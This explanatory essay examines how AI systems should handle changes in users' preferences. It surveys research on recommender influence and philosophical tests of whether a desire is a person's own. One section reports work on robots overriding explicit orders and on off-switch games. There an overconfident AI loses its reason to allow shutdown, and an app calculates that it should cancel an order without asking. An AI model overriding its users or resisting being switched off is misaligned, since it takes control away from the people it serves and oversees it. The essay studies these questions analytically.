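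An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, since the first exposure loses 100 points. But it also ignores later harm, so it will choose clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the reader trust the feed less afterwards. Planning further ahead therefore discourages some kinds of influence and encourages others.

Two notions avoid all these failures, largely by recommending inaction. The constrained notion does so in all five of the paper's examples and ParetoUD in four. Inaction is right for Bob but less clearly so for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while her AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, so any rule that uses only those numbers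 must recommend influencing both or neither. Many people, though, would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone.

One could object that the numbers leave out important facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false. The researchers reply that it would be very hard to include everything relevant in a model of a person, and that a general-purpose system will encounter too many kinds of influence for designers to handle each by hand. They still think AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose values are changing.

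### What a lagging assistant does to its user

An assistant with an old picture of someone may also slow that person's own development. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model in which influence runs both ways. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction *k* of the way towards her current values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the picture. She also learns from her circumstances, closing a fraction *w* of the gap between her values and those that would suit her situation. If her situation changes at a steady speed *v*, and one ignores friends and random variation, their equations imply that she trails behind it by

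$$\text{gap} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{k}\right)$$

Without an assistant, α is zero and the gap is *v*/*w*. The gap is twice that if α and *k* are both 0.1, and six times that if the assistant updates more slowly, with *k* at 0.02. She may not notice, since in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The model assumes this pull towards the old profile and doesn't measure it in real users. If the pull exists, an assistant could hold someone back even without a rule against change.

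### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, even though systems that people use every day will influence them anyway. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. Among these, the system must not set her cravings, goals, identity and values against one another for long, and the person she becomes must be able to endorse what happened. The system must also not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

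The remaining constraint limits influence. It compares her expected preferences under the system, θ, with those under some baseline:

$$\sum_t d\left(\theta_t^{\text{system}}, \theta_t^{\text{baseline}}\right) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad d\left(\theta_t^{\text{system}}, \theta_t^{\text{baseline}}\right) \le \delta \ \text{ at every step}$$

Here *d* measures distance, *B* limits the total influence and δ limits the difference at any one step. The baseline can be the absence of the system or an alternative to it. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor.

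The proposal improves on the earlier ones in two ways. The rule about beliefs can separate Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate and a nudge to exercise need not affect hers. The limit on influence would also be fairer to the convert on the cattle farm. The 2022 penalty applies to every steak she orders, whereas this limit applies only to the system's effect on her preferences, and selling steak to someone who already loves it changes them very little. But the system still has to estimate the baseline. If it wrongly predicts that she would have stayed vegetarian, it will attribute her whole conversion to itself, and it could reduce the measured influence by persuading her to become vegetarian again.

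The endorsement rule has the same flaw as the final-opinion standard, since Bob the believer would endorse his own conversion. Protecting him then depends on the other constraints, which won't always be enough. Suppose months of promotions give a vegetarian a taste for steak without telling her anything false. She ends up content and endorses the result, her beliefs are no less accurate, and she may feel no inner conflict. The main remaining constraint is the budget *B*. If *B* is zero, the system may not influence her at all, which brings back the excessive caution of the constrained notion, but if *B* is large, the rules allow the promotions.

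Kanwal and Tran don't specify the budget, the baseline or the measure of distance, and they report no experiment. They acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements, and warn that a baseline of no intervention suits some people badly, such as someone already sliding into addiction. Carroll and colleagues described a choice between doing very little and judging which influences are acceptable. Designers who use Constructive Alignment still have to make that judgement, but they have a more detailed list of what to judge.

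### When a machine overrides an order

A system can also resist a change by declining an explicit order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask when declining would help the person who gave the order. They argue that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch to manual driving.

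In their model, a person knows what she wants and a robot, meaning any autonomous system, does not. In each round she orders an action. She usually orders a good one but sometimes errs, and costly errors are less likely than cheap ones. The robot treats her orders as imperfect evidence of what she wants. From all of them together, it estimates how much she cares about each feature of an action, and then it does whatever scores best on that estimate, whether or not she ordered it. The researchers measure the benefit as

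$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{her order})\right]$$

where *R* is the true value to her. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot never does worse than that on average, and does better unless she never errs. If a customer taps the wrong dish once in fifty orders, an obedient app delivers the wrong dinner once in fifty, and an app that had learned her tastes perfectly would never do so. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It eventually gained more from overriding people who made more errors, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

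The results change if the robot's model leaves out something its user cares about. Suppose a food-ordering app describes dishes only by price and spiciness, and offers a cheap mild dish, an expensive hot one and one that is in between on both. A user orders the middle dish because it is the only halal one. Whatever weights the app gives to price and spiciness, one of the other dishes scores at least as well. The app therefore can't explain her order as a clear preference, and may treat it as a mistake every time she repeats it. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with too few.

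Their model also assumes that what the person wants never changes. The simplest version of their robot picks whichever preference best explains the entire history, so it is as slow to detect a change as an app that gives old orders as much weight as new ones. If the customer chooses between the same two dishes every night, the robot will keep delivering lentils until her steak orders outnumber her lentil orders, and will treat each steak order until then as a mistake. Overriding orders is most useful when the robot has learned a lot about someone, which is also when it is slowest to detect a change in what that person wants.

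Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their test) and counts how many, taken individually, would be the best choice under some plausible set of preferences. If too many wouldn't be, it keeps obeying. This improved the performance of robots with missing features and only slightly worsened that of the others. But a check limited to the first ten orders can't detect a change of mind ten years later, and even a repeated check might miss it, because ordering steak makes sense on its own.

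Related work examines when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a robot that can act at once or let a human switch it off. The robot has a reason to leave the switch enabled if it is unsure what the human wants and can learn something about this from the human's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this reason weakens if the human is irrational or the robot is overconfident, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes a similar point.

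The same logic applies when the vegetarian orders a steak. Suppose delivering it is worth 10 to her if she wants it and −10 if she ordered it by mistake, and cancelling is worth 0. If the app puts the probability of a mistake at 50 percent, letting her decide is worth 5 on average, provided she decides correctly. At 99 percent, it is worth only 0.1. If the app also assumes that she will give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, the value falls to about −0.1, so the app calculates that it should cancel without asking her. The 99 percent estimate may come entirely from an outdated profile.

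It also matters who is better informed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything relevant, and never needs to defer if it has all that information itself. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) holds that an agent that may refuse instructions needs a model of what the human intends and knows. If the app has information that tonight's "mushroom steak" contains beef and the vegetarian doesn't, it has a good reason to tell her before sending the dish. If she already knows and orders it anyway, the app's only remaining reason to refuse is her record of ordering lentils, which she also knows about.

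## Tests of whether a change is a person's own

A food delivery app should serve a customer who has come to like steak, but it should not profit from a taste that the app itself created, so it needs a way to tell the two cases apart. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system ought to follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it perhaps should ignore. Philosophers who study autonomy, which means governing one's own life, have long asked a closely related question about what makes a desire a person's own. A designer could turn each of their answers into a test for changes of mind, though every test gets some cases wrong.

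### Wanting to want it

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette. If she wishes she didn't have that desire, her wish is second-order, because it is about another desire. On Frankfurt's account, a desire that moves someone to act is her own when she wants it to move her. Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view, but added that this endorsement doesn't count if someone else has manipulated the reflection behind it.

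*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and she really wants to paint.

In the vegetarian's case, the test separates a lapse from a change of mind. She wants the steak either way, but in a lapse she also wishes she didn't. To apply the test, a system would have to know what she thinks of her own craving, which it can't learn from her order for steak.

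Frankfurt's test can count the wrong desire as a person's own. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman mention conservative gay Christians who feel torn between their attractions and their conviction that homosexuality is a sin. If such a man falls in love with another man and wishes he hadn't, the love fails the test. Many people would say that the love is his and that the wish to be rid of it came from his upbringing. Pettigrew asks more generally why someone whose first-order and second-order desires conflict should change the first-order ones, when she could resolve the conflict just as well by changing what she wants to want.

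A harder problem is that the two levels tend to change together. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his life with friends and volunteering, and prefers being someone with those priorities. If he adopts, he will come to put the child first and be glad to be a person who does. He asks at what time people must endorse a preference for it to count as theirs, and finds no good answer.

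If a desire counts as a person's own when they endorse it while they have it, then an addict who embraces his craving is autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If they must have endorsed it beforehand, almost nobody who undergoes a profound change will pass the test. Pettigrew, for example, doesn't now endorse the priorities he would have as a parent.

Endorsement afterwards is no safer as a test. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, meaning an attempt to steer a choice without removing any options, is acceptable if people are happy with it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is grateful when he learns what the government did. The nudge passes the test, though it seems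 plainly to violate his autonomy. Pettigrew calls this the problem of paternalism and credits the objection to recent work by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul. Carroll and colleagues found the same three options and much the same failures when they had an AI system maximise Bob's initial, real-time or final preferences.

There is some evidence that people can approve of something at the time but not later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to act against their values, adopt value judgments that weren't their own or form distorted beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderately or severely risky got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Yet some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted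 it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers don't treat the ratings as proof of manipulation, because people may simply like to defer. But a system that took a thumbs-up as endorsement would have counted some of the risky conversations as successes.

### How the change came about

Other philosophers look at the history of a desire. In a thought experiment from 1995, Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has chosen over many years to put her work above everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, when she thinks about it, wholeheartedly endorses her devotion. Mele thinks this endorsement isn't enough to make Beth as autonomous as Ann, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with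 values she cannot shed.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she views the process that produced it. Roughly, a desire is hers if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that stop her from thinking the matter over. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history.

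To apply this test, the delivery app could tell a customer that it had promoted steak to her for months because steak earns more. Her new taste for steak fails if she replies that she would never have gone along with that, and passes if she doesn't mind. The app is unusually well placed to test its own influence because it logs its promotions, but it has no record of other influences, such as what her partner said at dinner.

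Suppose, though, that our vegetarian gave up meat ten years ago because a friend invited her over and, without warning, showed her a film shot in a slaughterhouse. She would have refused to watch it if asked, and she still resents the trick. If a desire is hers only when she accepts how she acquired it, her vegetarianism has never been hers, even after ten years of living by it. Christman could reply that she objects to being tricked, not to what she learned from the film. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which parts of a desire's history matter to whether it is hers.

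The test also wrongly counts some changes as a person's own. For example, a woman's parents might teach her that a wife should adopt her husband's tastes. She marries a cattle farmer and comes to love steak. When someone explains how this happened, she doesn't resist the change. Christman's conditions on reflection might rule this change out, but she may be reflecting calmly and intelligently, using standards she got from her parents. To check how she came to hold those standards, she would need further standards.

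Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, also judges a change by its process. She calls a value change legitimate to the extent that the person determined its course and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, regardless of whether the new value is good. She takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what a friend hears in the music. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a platform's recommender shows Finley one jazz video after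 another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to love jazz either. The platform also had commercial reasons to keep showing the videos and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

One advantage of this account is that two people who disagree about jazz or meat could still reach the same verdict. Another is that it relies on facts a system might record, such as how quickly a feed filled up with one subject and whether the user had a working way to stop it. But being able to turn back is a poor requirement for some of the most deliberate changes people make. A woman who decides to have a child after years of thought cannot slow or reverse what parenthood does to her values. Finley's case raises the opposite problem, because Finley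 can close the app on any evening but by the third week no longer wants to. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and accepts that it will rule out some changes that would have been good.

### The true self

When people talk about temptation, they often say that the craving wasn't "really" them. A test based on this idea would count a new preference as genuine if it comes from the person's true self, or reveals what was there all along. To apply the test, a system would need some way to find out what a person's true self contains.

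In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published well-known experiments on how people decide whether a change is a person's own. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of them with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about someone "different from you in almost every way" who used to behave in one way and now behaves in another. Each participant saw four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a switch between cats and dogs. Half the sample saw each moral change in one direction and half saw it in reverse. Participants then said whether each change came from the person's true self, from the "surface self" that people acquire from society, or from neither.

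Participants attributed 68 percent of the good changes, 54 percent of the bad ones and 36 percent of the neutral ones to the true self. In the scenario about alcoholism, 65 percent attributed the change to the true self when the person changed for the better, and 35 percent did when the person changed for the worse. The pattern had exceptions, such as the story about a boss, where 59 percent attributed the bad change to the true self and 44 percent the good one. Since participants attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, people don't simply assume that whatever is bad in a person came from outside.

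The second experiment used changes that Americans disagree about. Four moved in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion or from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and four in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to change, and that their true self had then emerged.

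| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everybody read the same stories, so the differences must come from the readers. The gap was much larger than in the original study, where political views explained little of the variation. Participants knew almost nothing else about the person, which is one reason for caution. Someone who had known a convert for twenty years would have more evidence and might rely less on their own politics.

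In their review of this research, Strohminger and colleagues conclude that observers count whatever they themselves value as part of another person's true self. People with high psychopathy scores, who value morality less, also treat it as less central to who someone is. But misanthropes still believe that people are good deep down. The reviewers report the same belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Strohminger writes in *'True self' Journal Club* that she was not greatly surprised when several commentators doubted that the findings hold across cultures.

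Strohminger and colleagues call the true self a fiction, perhaps a useful one. They argue that its contents depend on the observer and that no evidence can refute a claim about it, since people will call even a thoroughly miserable or dishonest person good "deep down". The first reason is weaker than it looks, because jurors' sympathies may affect their verdict without changing what the defendant did. The second is a bigger problem for system designers, because a system cannot test for something that no observation could reveal.

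In practice, the true-self test relies on an observer's judgment, which can depend on the observer's politics. A liberal observer may wrongly reject a thoughtful atheist's conversion to Christianity, while a conservative observer may wrongly accept a gay man's announcement that he is now attracted to women, even if it followed months of pressure from his family.

### Who should judge

Suppose the app's designers ask the customer's family whether the steak is "really her". Her sister, an animal rights campaigner, says she isn't herself lately. Her brother, a cattle farmer, says she has finally stopped pretending. If they are like Lee and Feldman's participants, the designers will learn more about the sister and brother from these answers than about the customer.

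An AI judge that learned from people's ratings would have the same problem. If the raters were the liberals and conservatives in the table, the average authenticity scores across both groups would be 5.92 for the liberal changes and 5.49 for the conservative ones. If the sample had contained 414 conservatives and 218 liberals, the conservative changes would have scored higher, at 6.03 to 5.76. A model trained on those averages would learn to rate religious conversion as less authentic than environmentalism, or more authentic, depending on whom its developers recruited. It might also apply that ranking to millions of users, whereas the sister's opinion affects only one person.

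One partial safeguard is to ask the judge about the same change in reverse. A judge who thinks that a vegetarian who took up steak after six months with a new partner was led astray can be asked whether the same is true of a steak-eater who gave up meat after six months with a vegetarian. If the answers differ, the judge needs a reason other than the direction of the change. Designers could go further and describe only the process, leaving out what the person wanted before and after, which would suit Ammann's test. The description can still carry the bias, though, because one writer might say that a person "joined a cult" where another would say that she "found a church".

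Sharma and colleagues rated how far each user had handed a moral judgment over to the assistant, for instance by letting it declare that a partner was "toxic" without first working out what mattered to them. They didn't try to say whether a particular judgment was authentic, because they could seldom see what users valued. Their ratings are evidence only of risk, because users who hand over a judgment may still end up with one that suits their values.

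### Fit with earlier values

A system could also compare a change with its own record of the person, without using judges, and count a new preference as her own to the degree that it fits what she valued before. This approach has some merit because, as Brown remarks, someone who decided anew every week who she wanted to become probably wouldn't strike us as authentic. Sharma and colleagues also define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, so a judgment that conflicts with her values is at least suspicious.

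How well the comparison works depends on what is in the record. If the record contains only the vegetarian's past orders, and they give steak a probability of one in a thousand, that probability is the same whether she has thought about eating meat for a year or a thief has her phone. A record of her reasons would work better if she had avoided meat only for her health and her doctor now recommends eating it.

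But suppose she avoided meat for the animals' sake and, after long thought, has come to believe that their interests matter less than she supposed. Now the steak fits neither her habits nor her old values. This test is built to favour her old profile when she disagrees with it, so the more accurately a system represents her old values, the more reliably it will reject a change in them, even though that is the clearest kind of genuine change.

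Pettigrew makes a related objection to resolute choice, a theory of rational choice on which people should pick the plan that looks best to them now and then follow it exactly. Under this theory, someone who planned her whole life at twenty could never rationally act on a new preference, and Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should constrain her so tightly.

The test can also be too lenient. If the app updates her profile after every order, a two-year campaign of promotions could move her from lentils to fish, then to chicken, then to steak, with each step fitting her profile from the week before. To detect this, the app would have to compare her orders with a much older profile, but then it would again reject genuine changes of mind.

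### One person or several selves

Asking whether a change is a person's own assumes that there is one person with a settled point of view. If someone's preferences change often enough, she begins to look like a series of selves with different preferences, and it becomes hard to say which of them should endorse the change. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self.

It also becomes unclear whose autonomy matters. Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a particular time or choice, from global autonomy, which concerns a whole life. Pettigrew considers giving local autonomy to each self and global autonomy to the person made up of them. He objects that a self may last for years, so its autonomy is hardly local, and that the two kinds can conflict, with no rule for which takes priority. For example, when someone installs an app that will log her off social media after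 five minutes, she takes an option away from the self who will want to stay, but she may be guiding her life as a whole in a way she endorses. He calls this the binding problem.

Pettigrew acknowledges leaving these problems unsolved. Anyone who designs a system to follow a user model in effect takes a position on them anyway. For example, nearly all the data in a ten-year vegetarian's profile comes from her earlier selves. If the app weights every order equally, her present self gets about a thousandth of the total weight, even though only her present self will eat tonight's dinner.

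### Wanting less because less is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, uses the fable to discuss adaptive preferences, which are wants that have adjusted to what is available.

Suppose a woman applies five times for promotion at a firm that never promotes women, and comes to prefer her junior post. She means it, and ten years later she still prefers the post and is glad to be rid of her ambition, so she endorses the change by any standard. By then, even a comparison with her record would support the preference. Christman's question about history might show that the preference isn't her own, but only if she learned why the firm turned her down and minded.

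Her preference may still trouble us, for two reasons. It is weak evidence that the junior post is better for her, because she would probably have come to like it whether it was better or not. Her employer also gains from it, because once she no longer wants a promotion, the firm can claim to be giving her what she wants, and so can an assistant that stops sending her advertisements for senior jobs.

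Adaptation isn't always a bad sign. A runner whose injured knee ends her racing may take up swimming and come to love it more than she ever loved running. Few people would say that this new love isn't her own. Elster thought it mattered whether people adjust their wants deliberately or without noticing, but the runner may never have decided to change hers. She seems to differ from the office worker because an injury, which wronged nobody, closed off her options, whereas the office worker's firm acted unjustly. If so, the injustice is grounds for a complaint against the firm, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to treat the office worker's preference as a mistake.

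For a recommender, this is partly a practical matter, because it may have removed the options itself. If an app stopped listing lentil dishes and a customer then stopped ordering them, the app can list them again and track whether she orders them. If she ignores them for months, her loss of interest probably doesn't depend on their absence. This test is less informative for the office worker. If the firm opened promotions to women and she didn't apply, she might be content, or she might not believe that anything had changed. In either case, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to offer people more options, but little reason to withhold what they now ask for.

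### What a system could test without asking

The tests differ in how much of the evidence a system could collect by watching.

| Test | What the system would have to find out | Would behavioural data be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Whether she wants to have the new desire | No, though blocking an app or cancelling an order is a hint |
| Acceptance of the history | What caused the change, and whether she would reject that process | No; logs can show the system's own influence, but not her view of it |
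| Control over the process | Whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected the change | Partly; logs show which controls she had and used, but not pressure elsewhere |
| True self | Which desires belong to her hidden core | No, and her testimony couldn't settle it either |
| Fit with earlier values | What she valued before | Yes for habits; her reasons usually require her words |
| Adaptation | Whether her options had narrowed, and whether the preference survives their return | Partly, for options that the system controls |

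Feeds are especially poor at detecting endorsement. Brown cites a simplified version of the formula that social media companies use to rank posts. It weights and adds up the chances that a user will like, comment on or share a post and the time she is likely to spend on it, then subtracts points for clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. Nothing in it represents what she would like to be interested in. The next betting clip gets the same score for a man who hates himself for watching them as for a man who watches them happily.

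Observing more behaviour wouldn't necessarily help, since any record of choices fits absurd preferences as well as sensible ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. A system has to assume in advance which choices are errors, but the app was meant to determine whether the steak was one.

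That leaves fit with earlier habits as the only test in the table that a system could run entirely on records it already has, without talking to the user. Because it is easy to run, designers may well choose it first, although it is the test most biased towards the old profile.

Brown notes that people sometimes form a preference only when somebody asks about it, which complicates the tests that need a person's testimony. The unhappy lawyer may have felt no particular frustration until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law, and she may have come to want to paint only while thinking about the question. Brown doesn't consider her wish any less authentic for that, since people partly create themselves and often need others to prompt them. But an assistant that asks a customer "Do you really want to eat meat now?" may help produce the answer it then records.

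## Changes that no earlier profile could predict

User models are least reliable after an experience that teaches people something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes what they value. Philosophers call such experiences transformative. Having a first child is the standard example, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists moving to a new country, going to war, falling in love and facing a serious illness.

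### Deciding whether to have a child

People who wonder whether to have children often imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose the life they expect to find better. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in that way. She starts from decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, which tells a person to pick the option with the highest expected value:

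$$EV(\text{child}) = \sum_o P(o)\, V(o)$$

Here *o* stands for each way that having a child could turn out, *P* is its probability and *V* is its value to the person choosing. Rough estimates are good enough, but she needs some estimate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A prospective parent is choosing by what each life would be like for her.
2. Until she has a child of her own, she can't know what that is like.
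3. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't estimate its value to her, even roughly.
4. Without that value, she can't compare having a child with remaining childless.
5. So she can't rationally choose either of them on this basis.

For the second step, Paul borrows Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves the room and sees it. Until then, she can't tell whether it will delight or terrify her. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches you how to change a nappy, but not what it is like to create and raise a child. Special rules for deciding under ignorance don't help either. A cautious person might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would still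 have to know how bad each outcome is.

Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches you something you couldn't have learned otherwise, but it rarely changes your life. Having a first child also teaches you something you could only learn by doing it, and it often changes your core preferences too. You can't work out from your current preferences how good parenthood would be, and you may no longer have those preferences by the time you find out.

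Paul doesn't conclude that having children is irrational, because people can have reasons that don't depend on what parenthood will be like. *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) repeats the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's example of a queen who has a child because the throne needs an heir.

### Small, medium and big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued in *Opting*, a paper from the 1980s, that decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails at the subatomic scale and in outer space. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates small decisions with identical boxes of corn flakes on a supermarket shelf. Deliberating over them would be silly, so the shopper just picks one. Big decisions are hard or impossible to undo, and they change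 a person's core beliefs and desires, including the preferences they would use to weigh the options.

Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a decision knowingly "opting", and contrasts it with converting and drifting. Opting can change someone's behaviour in a week, whereas drifting happens gradually, without a single big choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which may begin with coffee and then dinner. No one step transforms the couple, but after several decades they have become people they couldn't have imagined.

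Since big decisions can't be made by rational choice, Ullmann-Margalit suggests trying to make them reasonably, by keeping the change gradual and leaving a way back. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. This advice is less useful to prospective parents, who can't have a child on a trial basis.

### Asking people who have been through it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the third step of Paul's argument. They imagine a closet at a funfair where visitors undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. You don't know what happens in the closet, but you can reasonably expect to value it too. Mixed reports also help you form expectations. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, you can treat your first durian as an even bet.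 Sharadin (2015) argues that people can form reasonable expectations about parenthood too. Parents predictably lose sleep and money, for instance, and most childless people know what that is like.

Dougherty and colleagues also think that Paul's argument would rule out making even ordinary choices rationally. Accepting a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so if nobody can put a value on parenthood, nobody can rationally accept a date.

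Dougherty and colleagues are right that you can know how good something is without knowing what it is like. But parenthood is much less predictable than the closet, because parents disagree about it. Dougherty and colleagues accept that sparse or conflicting evidence makes such decisions hard, but they consider this an ordinary problem, unrelated to the novelty of the experience.

Another difficulty is that parents' reports judge parenthood by the preferences of people who are already parents. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that decision theorists long assumed that preferences stay fixed. The standard theory therefore has no rule for choosing between the preferences people have now and the ones they will acquire. Pettigrew proposes using both. A prospective parent would consult statistics on how other people's preferences changed, then take a weighted average of what she wants now and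 what she would probably want later.

Suppose that a woman values a childless life at 6, and would continue to do so if she stayed childless. She values parenthood at 4 now but would value it at 9 as a parent. If *w* is the weight on her present preferences, parenthood is worth

$$4w + 9(1-w)$$

which is more than 6 only if *w* is below 0.6. Better statistics could improve the estimate of 9, but they couldn't tell her what *w* should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that this method treats a person's future self like somebody else.

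Paul's own solution relies on a higher-order preference, a preference about how one's preferences develop. Someone who can't know whether she would enjoy parenthood may still know whether she wants to find out. As Paul writes in a 2014 book, quoted by McQueen, "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". McQueen objects that this leaves out everyone else the choice affects, including the child. The solution also gives no guidance when both options would be transformative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

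McQueen recommends that people consult the values, roles and commitments they endorse. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But if she is committed to treating those who most need a doctor, she has a reason to go anyway. This seems a sound way for Julia to choose, but it doesn't help a system understand her after she returns. If she comes home and gives up medicine, the commitments that justified her trip no longer describe her.

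### A new parent seen through an old profile

A user model fitted to someone's earlier self will rate their later self as improbable, and more so the more deeply they have changed. Suppose that a woman has just had a baby. She now shops at four in the morning, no longer goes to the gym and turns down most invitations. If her old profile gives each new habit a 5 percent chance and treats the habits as independent, the probability of *k* new habits is

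$$P(k \text{ new habits} \mid \text{old profile}) = 0.05^k$$

A new mother may take up several new habits at once. If each has a probability of 1 in 20 under her earlier profile and they are treated as independent, three together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, and six have a probability of 1 in 64 million. A thief who breaks into her account to buy a laptop may depart from only one of her habits, so a detector that ranks accounts by how improbable their activity is would flag the new mother before the thief. Change-point detection might identify that her habits have changed, but not what she now prefers.

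Data from other people can largely solve this problem for common changes. Suppose one customer in a thousand has a first baby in any given month, and one new parent in ten develops this combination of six habits. The odds are then about 6,400 to 1 that she has had a baby rather than stayed the same. Paul's argument doesn't count against this use of the data, because the system only has to know what new parents tend to do, not what parenthood is like or whether she chose well.

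The method is less useful for rare changes. A company may have records of a million new parents but only three customers who left a job at a bank to join a silent religious order. Compared with their old profiles, all three would look like victims of fraud.

Even when a system recognises a new parent, other parents' data show only what parents want on average. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a statistic can mislead anyone who might belong to an exceptional group. In an example based on her work, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't rely on the figure of one half. Before a transformative experience, people often can't tell which of their traits will matter.

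Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, imagines two brothers, Charlie and Adam. Charlie felt joy and unconditional love when he first held his baby, but Adam might feel fear and resentment. A brother is about as close a comparison as a system could find, yet if it used Charlie's profile to update Adam's outdated one, the result would describe someone other than Adam.

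### Why better predictions would not settle the choice

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI systems can't make transformative choices rational, even though they can draw on far more testimony than any prospective parent could read. He assumes an unbiased AI that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so his objections don't depend on the faults of current models.

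His first objection is that the necessary data don't exist. In decision theory, the numbers for value have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures from a thermometer with an unknown scale. To convert a parent's numbers into yours, an AI would need two constants, *a* and *b*:

$$u_{\text{you}} = a\, u_{\text{parent}} + b$$

It could work them out from two outcomes whose values it knew on both scales, but Villiger thinks no such reference points exist. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, and liking something is only part of its value. An AI also can't learn which option is better from people's choices, because they didn't know which was better when they chose.

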